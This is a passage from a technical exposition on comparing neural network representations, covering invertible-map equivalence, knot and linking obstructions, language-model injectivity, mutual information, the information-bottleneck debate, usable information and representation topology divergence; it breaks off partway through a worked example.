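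The layers of a single network can also be equivalent under invertible maps. *Neural Networks, Manifolds, and Topology* (2014), a blog post by Christopher Olah, considers tanh layers with as many outputs as inputs. If the weight matrices are invertible, each layer is a homeomorphism onto its image, and so is the whole stack. In one of the post's examples, four hidden layers gradually pull apart two entangled spirals until a straight line separates them. Under the conditions of the theorem, the tangled spirals, the separated ones and every layer in between are equivalent, both before and after training.

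When the conditions fail, h can be discontinuous. For example, the encoding that lays the angles of the circle along a line jumps at 0°, so h has to cut the circle open. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity* (2025) gives a more realistic example with two classifiers. The second classifier's encoding is the same as the first's, except that it rotates the vectors of inputs for which one particular label is the most probable. No continuous map takes one representation to the other. Both encodings can be smooth if at least one of them merges inputs, but if both are injective, one of them has to be discontinuous.

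Language models satisfy the conditions trivially. A model with a maximum input length accepts only finitely many texts, every finite set is compact, and every function on a finite set of separate points is continuous. Requiring continuity therefore excludes no functions on that set.

For h to be a diffeomorphism, f and g must be smooth embeddings. On a compact input space, this means they must be smooth and injective, and a small step in any input direction must change the vector at a nonzero rate. The cubing map x → x³ fails this last condition at 0, where its slope is zero. *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning* (2026) states that a smooth injective map is a diffeomorphism onto its image if it stretches or shrinks distances between nearby points by no more than some fixed factor. A diffeomorphism therefore always relates two such encodings. ReLU networks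 have corners, so for them the argument guarantees only that h is a homeomorphism. It can fail to be a diffeomorphism when the corners fall at different inputs, as they did in the four-neuron ring code.

### A loop and a knot

The map between the two images is defined only on vectors that some input produces. A stricter standard would require a homeomorphism of the whole activation space that carries one image onto the other. For example, a knotted loop and a circle in three-dimensional space are homeomorphic, but no homeomorphism of the whole space carries one onto the other.

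Let one network with three units encode the angle θ as (cos θ, sin θ, 0), a plain loop. Let another encode it as

(sin θ + 2 sin 2θ, cos θ − 2 cos 2θ, −sin 3θ),

which traces a trefoil, the simplest knot. Both are smooth embeddings of the circle, so h exists and is a diffeomorphism between the two curves. To apply it, read off the angle from a point on the loop and go to the point of the trefoil with that angle. But no homeomorphism of three-dimensional space turns the loop into the trefoil.

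A counting argument from Bar-Natan (2015), in *Knots in Three and Four Dimensions*, proves that no homeomorphism of three-dimensional space turns a plain loop into a trefoil knot. A knot can be drawn on paper as separate arcs by breaking the lower strand at each crossing. The argument counts the ways to colour these arcs with three colours so that the arcs meeting at each crossing have either the same colour or three different colours. The plain loop is a single arc, so it has 3 colourings. The trefoil has three arcs, all of which meet at each crossing, so it has 3 colourings with one colour and 6 with three colours, for a total of 9. Any two drawings of the same knot are related by a series of small standard moves that don't change the count, and mirror images have equal counts. A homeomorphism of three-dimensional space can at most deform a knot and reflect it, so it can't change the number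 of colourings.

The obstacle disappears in four dimensions, where any closed curve can deform into the unit circle, as Wooster Physicists' *4D Unknot* (2021) illustrates with an animated trefoil. A strand blocked by another can move aside along the fourth axis, pass it, and move back. If each of the two networks gains a fourth unit that always outputs 0, a map of the whole space can now match their representations, even though the new units carry no information. Higher-dimensional shapes need more dimensions. According to Olah's post, 2n + 2 dimensions are enough to untangle any n-dimensional manifold, which is a smooth shape that looks flat up close.

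Silent units can remove every obstacle of this kind. Suppose f has p units and g has q units, both encodings are continuous, the input space is compact, and the encodings merge the same inputs. Pad both representations with zeros to p + q dimensions, so that x has the vector (f(x), 0) in one network and (0, g(x)) in the other. By a standard theorem of topology, h extends to a continuous map H from all p-dimensional vectors to q-dimensional ones, and its inverse extends to a continuous map K in the opposite direction. Neither H nor K need be invertible. Apply two maps in turn:

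(u, v) → (u, v + H(u)), then (u, v) → (u − K(v), v).

Each map can be undone by reversing its addition or subtraction, so each is a homeomorphism of the whole space. The first takes (f(x), 0) to (f(x), g(x)), because H(f(x)) = g(x). The second takes (f(x), g(x)) to (0, g(x)), because K(g(x)) = f(x). Requiring the map to cover the whole space therefore restricts the match only when the space is narrow.

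Narrow spaces do occur when researchers fit h with an invertible network, as *DFORM* does, because such a network often acts on the whole space at a fixed width. The standard example of the problem this causes is two linked rings, like neighbouring links in a chain. Ren and Lim (2026), in *Low-dimensional topology of deep neural networks*, measure the entanglement by the linking number, which counts how many times one curve winds through the other. It is 1 or −1 for the linked rings and 0 for two separate ones. An appendix to the paper shows that a homeomorphism of three-dimensional space can change only the sign of this number, so invertible networks built as such maps cannot unlink the rings at any depth. If one network represents two classes as linked rings and another represents them as separate rings, a homeomorphism still matches the images, but an invertible three-dimensional network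 would fail to fit that homeomorphism because the network is too narrow.

The linking number does affect what a classifier can do, however. No plane can separate linked rings, and Ren and Lim prove that ReLU layers of width three cannot make them separable at any depth. Two representations can therefore match perfectly on their images even though such a narrow network can use only one of them.

### Finite samples

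Experiments compare n vectors from one network with n vectors from another, not the encodings' whole images. For these finite sets, even requiring the map to be invertible on the whole space adds no constraint.

Michor and Vizman's *n-transitivity of certain diffeomorphism groups* contains a theorem that applies to every connected smooth space of two or more dimensions, including ordinary activation space. For any n distinct points x₁, …, xₙ and any other n distinct points y₁, …, yₙ, some diffeomorphism of the whole space sends each xᵢ to yᵢ. This property is called n-transitivity.

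The proof treats a list of n distinct points as a single point in a larger space of such lists. Smooth flows can move each of the n points slightly in any direction, independently of the others, so every list close to a given list is reachable from it. The lists reachable from a given starting list therefore form an open region. Different regions cannot overlap, since if a third list is reachable from two lists, those two are reachable from each other. The space of all lists is connected because, in two or more dimensions, points can always go around one another. A connected space cannot split into several separate open regions, so there is only one region, and every list is reachable from every other.

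If two layers differ in width, we can pad the narrower one with silent units. As long as each network gives its n inputs n different vectors, some smooth invertible map of the whole space takes each input's vector in one layer exactly to its vector in the other. No finite sample of this kind, however large, can then refute the claim that a diffeomorphism relates the two representations. Data can refute it only by including a pair of inputs that one network maps to the same vector and the other maps to different vectors. Michor and Vizman also prove the theorem for diffeomorphisms that preserve volume, so allowing only those maps would not help.

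Symmetry constraints, by contrast, can rule out a match. *On the n-transitivity of the group of equivariant diffeomorphisms* (2024) studies maps that must commute with a given set of symmetries. For example, a map of the plane might have to commute with reflection in a vertical axis. The reflection leaves each point on the axis fixed, so it must also fix that point's image, which therefore lies on the axis too. A single data point on the axis with its counterpart off the axis would refute the match.

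The other exception is a single dimension. Points on a line cannot go around each other, so a continuous invertible map must either keep their order or reverse it. From any given ordering of n points, only 2 of the n! possible orderings can be reached, which for ten inputs is 2 out of 3,628,800. If one unit in each of two networks ranks the same ten inputs in the same or reverse order, that is strong evidence that the match is not chance, since two random rankings would match this way about once in 1.8 million cases. Adding one silent unit to each network removes this evidence, because a diffeomorphism of the plane can put the points in any order.

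### The linear counterpart

Invertible linear maps cause the same problem, but only when the layer has at least as many neurons as the dataset has examples. Kornblith and colleagues proved this as Theorem 1 of their 2019 paper. Let X and Y be activation matrices with n rows (one per example) and p columns (one per neuron), both of rank n, which requires p ≥ n. Let s be a score that does not change when an invertible linear map is applied to its first argument. Then s(X, Z) = s(Y, Z) for every matrix Z, so the score cannot distinguish X from Y.

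The n rows of X are linearly independent, so one can add p − n further rows to complete X to an invertible p × p matrix X′. Y can be completed to Y′ in the same way. The linear map is then A = X′⁻¹Y′. It satisfies X′A = Y′, and the first n rows of this equation give XA = Y. Since A is invertible, s(X, Z) = s(XA, Z) = s(Y, Z).

The columns of a rank-n matrix with n rows can be combined linearly to give any column of n numbers. A linear readout can therefore produce any labelling of the n inputs from any such representation, so all these representations are equivalent for linear readout. CCA centres the columns first, so the problem starts at width n − 1, where all the canonical correlations can equal 1 for unrelated networks.

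Linear and nonlinear invariance differ in how many inputs they are guaranteed to match. For a layer of 512 units, linear invariance guarantees a perfect match on up to 512 inputs in general position. With 10,000 inputs, a perfect linear match can fail, so finding one is evidence that the representations are similar. Diffeomorphisms can match any number of inputs once the layers have at least two units.

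Collecting more inputs is not always practical. Kornblith and colleagues point out that some convolutional networks have layers with more units than there are training examples, so a linearly invariant score would need more inputs than the training set contains. They also object that networks trained from different starting weights develop similar large principal components, and a score that ignores the scale of each direction cannot distinguish two networks that agree only on these components from two that agree only on tiny ones. They therefore chose a score that is invariant only to orthogonal maps and uniform scaling.

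Allowing fewer maps is not an option in some parts of a network. The attention step of a transformer compares a query vector with a key vector by their dot product. If we multiply every query by an invertible matrix and every key by the inverse transpose of that matrix, all the dot products stay the same. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, argue that anything that changes as a result, such as the angle between two keys, is a property of the particular weights, not of the function the network computes. A comparison meant to be about the function has to be unaffected by all invertible linear maps at those points, and the only way to avoid the theorem's conclusion is to use more inputs than the vectors have entries.

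Yao and colleagues apply the theorem to the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, the conjecture that different models converge on a common representation. They note that on a finite sample, convergence up to invertible linear maps can become "near-trivial". They also hold that a claim about representations is stronger the larger the group of maps under which it remains true. This is right for a claim about one representation, such as the dimension of the space it fills. But the claim that two representations are the same becomes weaker as the group grows, because it is easier to satisfy. Once the group includes every invertible map, the claim holds for any two injective encodings.

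### What the match leaves open

A match under h does not imply that the two sets of vectors have similar shapes. When an encoding is discontinuous, the images can differ in topology, like the circle and the line. When both encodings are continuous and the input space is compact, the images have the same topology, but their distances can still differ greatly. A match between finite samples implies even less about shape. For example, a diffeomorphism of the plane can map eight evenly spaced points on a circle to eight points scattered at random over the plane, but only the circle's points look like a loop when neighbours are joined. An unpaired measure computed from distances can distinguish the two sets.

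The match also doesn't imply that h is simple. Suppose f stores a message unencrypted and g stores it encrypted. Both encodings are injective, so they are equivalent under the theorem, and one direction of h is decryption. Decryption can be computed with the key but may be infeasible without it, and a later layer that has to use the message doesn't have the key.

Even a simple h can be useless when activations are noisy. Suppose one unit encodes a number x between 0 and 1 as x, and another encodes it as x⁹. The second encoding is continuous and injective, and without noise the ninth root recovers x exactly. But 0.6⁹ is about 0.01, so all inputs from 0 to 0.6 fall in an interval of width 0.01, and noise of that size makes them largely indistinguishable.

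The existence of h does not mean that anyone can learn it from data. Suppose a diffeomorphism fits n pairs of vectors perfectly, and a new input adds one more pair. The theorem of Michor and Vizman, applied to all n + 1 points, implies that some diffeomorphism fits the first n pairs and sends the new vector to its true partner, while others fit the same n pairs and send it to any other point not already taken. The n pairs give no reason to prefer one of these maps. A fitted map can predict the new vector's partner only if researchers have limited the candidates beforehand, for instance to maps that bend gently or that a small network can compute. The accuracy of the prediction then depends on the choice of limit as much as on how well the representations match.

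## What can mutual information say about networks that keep all their input?

A standard that allows every invertible map can tell two networks apart only if at least one of them gives different inputs the same representation. According to a proof from October 2025, large language models almost certainly never do this. That is a problem for mutual information, the best-known measure that is unchanged by every invertible map.

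### Why language models keep their prompts apart

*Language Models Are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) studies decoder-only transformers, the usual design for language models. A prompt is a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) from a fixed vocabulary. At each position, the model computes a vector from that token and the ones before it, and it predicts the next token from the vector at the last position. The paper's theorem is about the map from the whole prompt to this last vector.

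Some components of a transformer map different vectors to the same output. Normalization subtracts the mean of a vector's entries, so (1, 2, 3) and (2, 3, 4) give the same result. But there are only finitely many prompts up to a given length, and whether two of them end at the same vector depends on the model's parameters. The proof shows in three steps that two different prompts almost never end at the same vector.

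1. **The last vector is a real-analytic function of the parameters.** This means that near any parameter setting it equals a convergent power series. Sums, products, exponentials and quotients with nonzero denominators are all analytic, and so are their compositions. A transformer consists of such operations if its activation function is analytic too. Nikolaou and colleagues surveyed 18 widely used models, including Llama 3, Qwen 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and all 18 met this condition.
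2. **Collisions occupy a set of measure zero.** Take two different prompts, and let h(θ) be the squared distance between their last vectors under parameters θ. An analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set without volume, in the way that a line has no area. One parameter setting that separates the prompts rules out the first possibility. If the prompts differ in length or in the last token, reduce the network to its token and position embeddings. If they differ earlier, set one attention head so that the last position copies the token at the first mismatch. There are finitely many pairs of prompts, so all the collision sets together still have no volume, and random starting weights land there with probability zero.
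3. **Gradient descent does not enter that set.** One training step moves θ to θ − η∇L(θ), where L is the loss and η is a step size between 0 and 1. Except on a set of measure zero, this map is locally invertible. It can stretch and bend a region of parameter space, but it can't flatten a region with volume into one without. Only a negligible set of starting points could therefore lead to a collision, after any finite number of steps and for any choice of training batches.

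Whether a unit gives different inputs different values can depend on its activation function. A tanh(wx + b) unit gives the inputs 1 and 2 the same value only if w = 0, which is a line in the (w, b) plane. A ReLU unit gives both inputs the value 0 whenever w + b and 2w + b are both negative, which is a region of the plane. If w and b are independent standard normal variables, the ReLU unit does this about 45% of the time.

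*Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (von Strauss, 2025) extends the theorem by treating each layer separately. For each layer, either some pair of prompts collides under all parameters, or, for almost all parameters, no pair does. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) sketches a small change to the theorem's proof that extends it to the model's output probabilities.

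The theorem holds at initialization too, so an invertible map relates the last vectors of a trained model to those of a model with random weights. Researchers should therefore expect the vacuous equivalence in any paired comparison of language models that allows every invertible map.

The proof treats parameters and activations as real numbers, whereas computers round them. von Strauss argues that the result extends to smooth optimizers such as Adam, but he excludes clipping, hard projections and low-precision updates, which are all common. With rounding, some sufficiently long prompts must produce the same vector. The last vector of Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 entries, so if they are stored as 16-bit numbers, it can take at most 2^65,536 values. The vocabulary has about 128,000 tokens, or 17 bits per token, so there are more prompts of 3,900 tokens than possible vectors, although nobody could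 find two that share a vector by search.

### What the collision tests add

Nikolaou and colleagues also looked for collisions directly. They sampled 100,000 prompts from Wikipedia, web text, a mixed text corpus and Python code, and compared the last vectors of all pairs, about 5 billion, in the GPT-2 and Gemma 3 families and four other models. They counted a distance below 10⁻⁶ as a collision and found none. The table gives the smallest distance for the four other models.

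| Model | First layer | Middle layer | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.001 | 0.129 | 0.620 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.002 | 0.187 | 1.274 |
| Phi-4-mini | 0.014 | 1.336 | 9.020 |
| TinyStories-33M | 0.029 | 1.434 | 2.793 |

The closest pairs they inspected were nearly identical code snippets, which typically differed only in the number of line breaks at the end. In a harder test, they took the ten prompts with the closest vectors, appended every token in the vocabulary to each, and compared the results. None of these more than 343 billion further pairs collided either.

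These tests cover a tiny share of all prompts, so they can't establish injectivity. *How Private Are DNA Embeddings?* (2026) gives the same caveat about its own collision check on a genomic model. The tests do show how far apart typical prompts lie, but a distance of 0.6 means little without the length of the vectors. Von Strauss found that distances grow with depth mainly because the vectors get longer, and that the separation stays roughly level across layers once it is divided by the average length.

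The theorem allows exceptions, and Nikolaou and colleagues show how to build them. If two vocabulary items have the same embedding, replacing one with the other in a prompt doesn't change the prompt's representation. If two positions have the same position embedding, one can set the remaining weights so that prompts differing only at those positions get the same representation. Ordinary training reaches such settings with probability zero.

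### Networks that do merge inputs

Image classifiers often contain operations that map different inputs to the same output. Max-pooling keeps only the largest activation in each small block, so changing the others doesn't affect later layers as long as they stay smaller. A ReLU layer outputs all zeros for any input that switches off all its units. The last step, which picks a label, merges all images given the same label.

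A network that merges some possible images may still keep those in a test set distinct. In *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks*, Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues (2018) trained a network with two max-pooling steps to recognize handwritten digits and recorded only whether each activation was above or below zero. Even these coarse records were different for virtually all of the 10,000 test images, in every layer and throughout training.

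Width largely explains why networks can keep all their input. In the ReLU example, one unit with random weights merges the inputs 1 and 2 with probability 0.45, but a layer of ten independent units does so with probability 0.45¹⁰, or about 1 in 3,000. A trained classifier can still come close to merging whole classes. In the digit network, images of the same class moved closer together in the later layers during training. If the ten classes collapsed to ten points, a measure invariant to invertible maps could detect the collapse. But as long as the points in each cluster remain distinct, however close, the encoding is injective on the data.

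### Injective, but only just

Exact injectivity requires only that different inputs have representations a nonzero distance apart. But any method of reading a real network has to cope with noise or rounding, so the size of those distances matters too.

von Strauss measured the difference in Llama and Qwen models with prompts drawn from 100,000 texts. With activations at full precision or rounded to 8 bits, he found no collisions. With activations rounded to 4 bits, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had 1,713 colliding pairs, most of them in deep layers. The threshold is easy to derive. Suppose rounding moves each entry to the nearest multiple of δ. Two vectors that round to the same result differ by at most δ in each of their d entries, so they are at most δ√d apart. If the smallest distance between prompts exceeds δ√d, no collision can occur. For Llama's 4,096 entries, √d is 64.

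Nikolaou and colleagues also rounded to 4 bits and saw no collisions, but they rounded the weights. A model with coarse weights still computes finely graded activations, so the argument for injectivity roughly applies to it. Rounding the activations themselves discards the fine differences that keep prompts apart.

Changing a token can also have a smaller effect on the network's vectors when the prompt is longer. Von Strauss compared prompts of equal length and divided the distance between their vectors by the number of tokens that differed. For the least separated pairs, this ratio shrank as prompts grew from 16 to 512 tokens, so a smaller amount of noise or rounding could hide a changed token in a longer prompt.

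### Mutual information between two encodings

Mutual information measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. It builds on entropy, which for a random input X with probabilities p(x) is

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x),

measured in bits. Eight equally likely inputs have an entropy of log₂ 8 = 3 bits. The mutual information between A and B is

I(A; B) = H(A) + H(B) − H(A, B),

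where H(A, B) is the entropy of the pair. It is zero if A and B are independent.

Entropy depends only on the probabilities of the values, not on the values themselves. An invertible map h can change the vectors but not their probabilities, so H(h(A)) = H(A) and H(h(A), B) = H(A, B). Mutual information is therefore invariant to every invertible map, which puts it at the top of the ladder of groups.

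Let f and g be two injective encodings of X. Each vector f(x) has the probability of its input x, so H(f(X)) = H(X), and likewise H(g(X)) = H(X). The pair (f(x), g(x)) also identifies x, so its entropy is H(X) too. Then

I(f(X); g(X)) = H(X) + H(X) − H(X) = H(X).

Any two injective encodings of the same discrete inputs have mutual information equal to the entropy of the input. For 10,000 equally likely images this is 13.3 bits. For the eight angles from earlier sections it is 3 bits, even if one encoding scatters the angles at random.

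The same formula gives the values in the next table. The last two rows use the adding networks, with all 3,481 input pairs equally likely.

| First encoding | Second encoding | Mutual information in bits |
|---|---|---|
| Circle, eight angles | Ellipse or bent loop | 3 |
| Circle, eight angles | Eight random distinct points | 3 |
| Circle, eight angles | cos θ alone | 2.25 |
| cos θ alone | sin θ alone | 1.5 |
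| Torus | Disc | 10.78 |
| Disc | Clock circle | 5.88 |

The cosine merges 45° with 315°, 90° with 270° and 135° with 225°, which loses 0.75 of the input's 3 bits. The sine merges different pairs, so the two share only half of the input's entropy. Exact mutual information thus depends only on which inputs each network merges and how probable those inputs are.

Mutual information is also sensitive to tiny differences in the activations. The ideal disc holds 10.78 bits because it maps (a, b) and (b, a) to the same point. If the small remaining variance in a trained network separates the two at all, the value rises to 11.77 bits, the same as for the torus, even though a plot of the activations would look unchanged.

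With continuous inputs and no noise, mutual information is usually infinite. Suppose X is uniform between 0 and 1, and two units encode it as X and X⁹. Divide the interval into 2ᵏ equal cells. Each unit determines which cell X is in, and the cell has an entropy of k bits, so the two units share at least k bits. This holds for every k, so they share infinitely many. Mutual information also no longer reveals when a representation merges inputs. If θ ranges over the whole circle, cos θ still shares infinite information with the full encoding, even though it merges θ with −θ.

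Kornblith and colleagues rejected mutual information as a similarity measure in 2019 for closely related reasons. If two representations are deterministic functions of the same input, each shares at least as much information with the input as with the other. By this measure, a layer is therefore at least as similar to the raw pixels as to any layer of another network. They added that in a fully invertible network, the information shared by any two layers equals the entropy of the input, so the measure can't show which layers are more similar.

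### The information-bottleneck dispute

The same problem was behind a long argument over how networks learn. In 2015 Tishby and Zaslavsky proposed describing each layer T by the information I(T; Y) it holds about the correct answer and the information I(X; T) it holds about the input. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby reported in 2017 that training has a fitting phase, in which I(T; Y) rises, and a longer compression phase, in which I(X; T) falls. They linked this apparent loss of irrelevant detail to good performance on new data.

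Their test network had tanh units and 4,096 equally likely inputs, so H(X) was 12 bits. Because tanh is strictly increasing, such a network maps these inputs to distinct activations for almost all weights, even in a layer of three units. The true I(X; T) therefore stayed at 12 bits throughout training, as Goldfeld and colleagues pointed out.

The earlier experiments divided each unit's range into bins and counted two inputs as identical if all their activations fell into the same bins. When Goldfeld and colleagues made the bins smaller, the curves approached 12 bits and the compression disappeared. A binned estimate falls when vectors move close together, so the falling curves reflected geometric clustering.

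To study this, they added random noise to every unit, which makes the true information finite and variable. In the tanh network, the information in the fifth layer rose until about epoch 28 of training, while the vectors spread out. It began to drop around epoch 80, as inputs formed clusters. They then trained a second network with a penalty that keeps the weight matrices close to orthonormal. Its units did not saturate, the clusters did not form, and the compression disappeared. This network classified 98% of test inputs correctly, compared with 97% for the first. This is only one pair of small networks, but it is some evidence against the idea that good performance requires compression.

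*Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) summarizes several of the mixed results that other groups got with other networks and estimators. Saxe and colleagues found no compression phase with ReLU units in 2018, but Gabrié and colleagues found compression with ReLU in 2019 when the task contained irrelevant information. A 2023 study reported both phases in a larger image classifier.

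The dispute has since moved to language models. *Learning is Forgetting* (2026) reports two phases in the pre-training of models with 7 and 32 billion parameters. Estimated information about the outputs rises first, and then estimated information about the input falls. A model with 1 billion parameters completed the first phase but did not approach the theoretical optimum. The estimates of input information must reflect a coarser description of the prompts or the vectors, because the exact information that the last vector holds about the whole prompt is constant in an injective network.

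*What do your logits know?* (2026) cautions that nothing guarantees convergence to an optimal bottleneck, and that even late layers retain rich information. Nikolaou and colleagues go further, arguing that learning can't proceed layer by layer purely through compression if all information survives. Their argument rules out exact loss of information but still allows geometric compression, where a network places inputs so close together that later layers treat them alike.

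### What added noise changes

Mutual information becomes a useful measure for networks that keep all their input when noise is added to their representations. Goldfeld and colleagues compute T = f(X) + Z, where Z is Gaussian noise with the same standard deviation β in every unit. Then I(X; T) is roughly the logarithm of the number of clusters that the noise leaves distinguishable.

Adding noise removes most of the invariance. Suppose the eight angles lie on a circle of radius 1, with noise of standard deviation 0.1 in each coordinate. Neighbouring points are 0.77 apart, so the noisy vector almost always identifies the angle and carries almost exactly 3 bits. If the circle shrinks to radius 0.1, the information falls below 0.6 bits, even though multiplying all activations by a constant is an invertible map. With equal noise in every unit, only rotations, reflections and translations are sure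 to leave the information unchanged. Linear CKA is invariant to all of these and also to overall scale.

Measured compression depends on the noise level as well as the network. In the tanh network, compression was clear at β = 0.005 but very mild at β = 0.01, because the larger noise had already blurred inputs of the same class before their clusters tightened. Goldfeld and colleagues therefore want the noise to be part of the network's normal operation. A digit classifier made 50 errors on its validation images whether it was trained without noise or with β = 0.05. It made 86 errors with β = 0.2 and about 2,200 with β = 0.5.

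Mutual information is also hard to estimate, because the number of samples needed for a reliable estimate grows exponentially with the number of units. For one of their small networks, the researchers would have needed 4 billion samples to guarantee a reliable estimate. They used 4 million, after checking that more did not change the result.

### Information that a limited decoder can use

The other repair leaves the representation alone and limits whoever reads it. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) starts from encrypted messages, whose mutual information with their contents is high even though an opponent without the key can't read them. The remedy is to choose a set V of allowed decoders and ask how well the best of them predicts a target Y. A decoder f takes a vector z and returns a probability for each possible value of Y. Define

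H_V(Y | Z) = the lowest average of −log₂ f(Y given Z) over all f in V,

and let H_V(Y | ∅) be the same quantity for decoders that receive no vector. The usable information is the improvement:

I_V(Z → Y) = H_V(Y | ∅) − H_V(Y | Z).

If V contains every possible decoder, this equals ordinary mutual information. The arrow marks the direction of decoding, since decoding Y from Z may be easy even when decoding Z from Y is hard.

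In the XOR network from the previous section, for example, the four-unit layer is injective, so it has the same 1 bit of ordinary mutual information with the answer as the raw inputs. Suppose V contains only linear classifiers, which apply a logistic function to a weighted sum. The best such classifier on the raw inputs always assigns probability ½ to each answer, so the usable information is 0. On the four-unit layer, a threshold on the sum of the activations separates the answers, so the usable information is 1 bit.

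A network layer can thus increase usable information, though it can never increase mutual information. *Data Checklist* (2024) explains that such processing creates no new information and only makes the existing information easier to use. The increase also shows that usable information is not invariant to every invertible map. It is invariant to a map h only if the decoder family V still contains every decoder after h or its inverse is placed in front. For linear classifiers, only invertible affine maps meet this condition in general. As V grows, usable information becomes invariant to more maps, and the vacuous equivalence returns once V contains every decoder.

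Almudévar and Ortega (2026), in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, turn the idea into a similarity score. They predict each representation from the other with the best map in V, measure the share of variance explained, and keep the lower of the two values. For example, a linear map predicts the disc from the torus perfectly. In the other direction, the best guess for cos θₐ is (cos θₐ + cos θᵦ)/2, because the disc does not preserve the order of the two numbers. This guess explains half the variance, so the score is 0.5, and a more powerful decoder can't raise it.

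For injective encodings, by contrast, the score depends on V. Almudévar and Ortega prove that a larger V never lowers it, and they confirmed this on 12,459 pairs of layers from 58 image classifiers. Scores were highest for affine maps, lower for rotations with scaling, and lowest for rotations alone. A score of 1 is therefore weaker evidence of similarity when V is larger, so researchers also have to decide how to limit the maps. In fully connected networks, linear fits between the score for rotations with scaling and standard measures explained 94% of the variance for CKA, 91% for RSA and 65% for SVCCA, the variant of CCA that discards low-variance directions.

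Their score is also not invariant to invertible linear maps, even though it uses affine decoders. Stretching the representation being predicted along one direction increases that direction's share of the variance, so this stretching can change any score below 1.

In language models, usable information can fall far short of the total. In *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language*, Badger (2026) trained small transformers to predict the next token, froze them, and trained a second network to reconstruct the prompt of up to 512 tokens from the last vector alone. The second network recovered 5.0% of the tokens, compared with 4.7% from a transformer with random weights. A transformer of the same size trained to regenerate its input recovered 43% of the tokens, and 95% for prompts half as long. The 5.0% figure depends on the decoder and on a training budget of about a day on one modern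 GPU, so the vector could determine more of the prompt than the decoder recovered.

Nikolaou and colleagues reached 100% with an algorithm that uses the model and the vectors at every position of a layer, rather than only the last vector. It works from left to right, trying candidate tokens until the model reproduces the next vector, and uses the model's gradients to choose which tokens to try first. On 100 prompts of 20 tokens each, it recovered every token from GPT-2 Small in an average of 28 seconds per prompt. Nikolaou and colleagues leave open whether anyone can recover a prompt efficiently from its last vector alone.

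## What do topology-based measures compute, and what do they ignore?

Topology-based measures depend on distances between points, so they are not invariant to all the maps in the homeomorphism row of the ladder, even though those maps preserve connectedness, loops and voids. An experiment yields only a finite set of vectors, and a homeomorphism can match any two finite sets of the same size. To find a loop in such data, a method must therefore use distances to decide which points are close enough to count as joined.

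### From points to a barcode

Persistent homology avoids choosing a single cut-off by trying every distance in turn. The most common version, the Vietoris–Rips filtration, works as follows.

1. Compute the distance between every two points, and set a threshold α to 0, so that all points are separate.
2. Raise α. Whenever two points are at most α apart, draw an edge between them.
3. Fill in every triangle whose three corners all have edges between them, every tetrahedron whose four corners do, and so on in higher dimensions.
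4. Record the α at which each cluster, loop or void appears, and the α at which it disappears. A cluster disappears when it merges with another, and a loop or void disappears when filled-in pieces close it.
5. List the resulting intervals. This list is the barcode, and each interval is a bar.

The eight angles on a circle of radius 1 form eight clusters at α = 0. Neighbours are 0.77 apart, so at α = 0.77 all eight edges of the ring appear, which leaves one cluster and creates one loop. At 1.41 the method joins points two steps apart and fills in the triangles between three consecutive points, but these triangles leave the middle open. The loop ends at 1.85, when the points for 0°, 135° and 270° form a triangle that covers the centre. The barcode has seven cluster bars from 0 to 0.77, one cluster bar that never ends, and one loop bar from 0.77 to 1.85.

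Doubling the circle's first coordinate gives an ellipse with a different barcode. The points for 0°, 45° and 315° merge at α = 0.92, and so do the three points opposite them. The ring closes at 1.44, the distance between the points for 45° and 90°. At α = 2 the points for 90° and 270° join across the short axis and divide the loop into two. Both loops end at 2.22, so the ellipse has two loop bars, one from 1.44 to 2.22 and one from 2 to 2.22.

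The stretch has changed the length of every finite bar and added a new one. The number of long bars is more stable, especially for dense samples, so researchers estimate Betti numbers by counting the long bars and treating the short ones as noise. Most of the measures in this section also use the lengths of the bars.

### Two sets of distances for the same inputs

A barcode describes one set of points and doesn't record which input produced which point. *Representation Topology Divergence* (Barannikov, Trofimov and colleagues, 2022) introduced a paired measure, RTD. *Topological Data Analysis for Neural Network Analysis* (2023) describes RTD as a comparison of two Vietoris–Rips filtrations on the same points.

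1. Compute the n × n matrix w of distances between the inputs' vectors in one network, and the matrix w̃ for the other network. The two layers may differ in width.
2. Divide each matrix by its 0.9 quantile, the value that 90% of its entries do not exceed.
3. Take the elementwise minimum, min(w, w̃). Two inputs are close in this matrix if they are close in at least one of the networks, so at every threshold its graph is the union of the two networks' graphs.
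4. Build an auxiliary graph that contains both w and min(w, w̃).
5. Compute the barcode of the auxiliary graph and add up the lengths of its loop bars. The result is RTD(w, w̃).
6. Exchange w and w̃, repeat, and average the two results.

The auxiliary graph has 2n + 1 nodes. Each input i has two nodes, Aᵢ for the first network and Bᵢ for the union, and there is one extra node, O.

| Pair of nodes | Length of the edge |
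|---|---|
| Aᵢ and Aⱼ | wᵢⱼ |
| Bᵢ and Bⱼ | min(wᵢⱼ, w̃ᵢⱼ) |
| Aᵢ and Bᵢ | 0 |
| Aᵢ and Bⱼ, with i < j | wᵢⱼ |
| Aᵢ and Bⱼ, with i > j | Infinite (never joined) |
| O and Aᵢ | 0 |
| O and Bᵢ | Infinite (never joined) |

The node O is connected to every A node from the start. If the union joins two inputs that the first network still keeps in separate clusters, one route between them runs through the B nodes and another through O, and together they form a loop. The loop disappears when the first network joins the same two clusters, so the length of its bar is the delay between the union joining them and the first network doing so.

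In a small example, two networks each have one unit. The first maps inputs 1, 2 and 3 to 0, 1 and 3, and the second maps them to 0, 2 and 3.

| Pair of inputs | w | w̃ | Minimum | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 and 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 and 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

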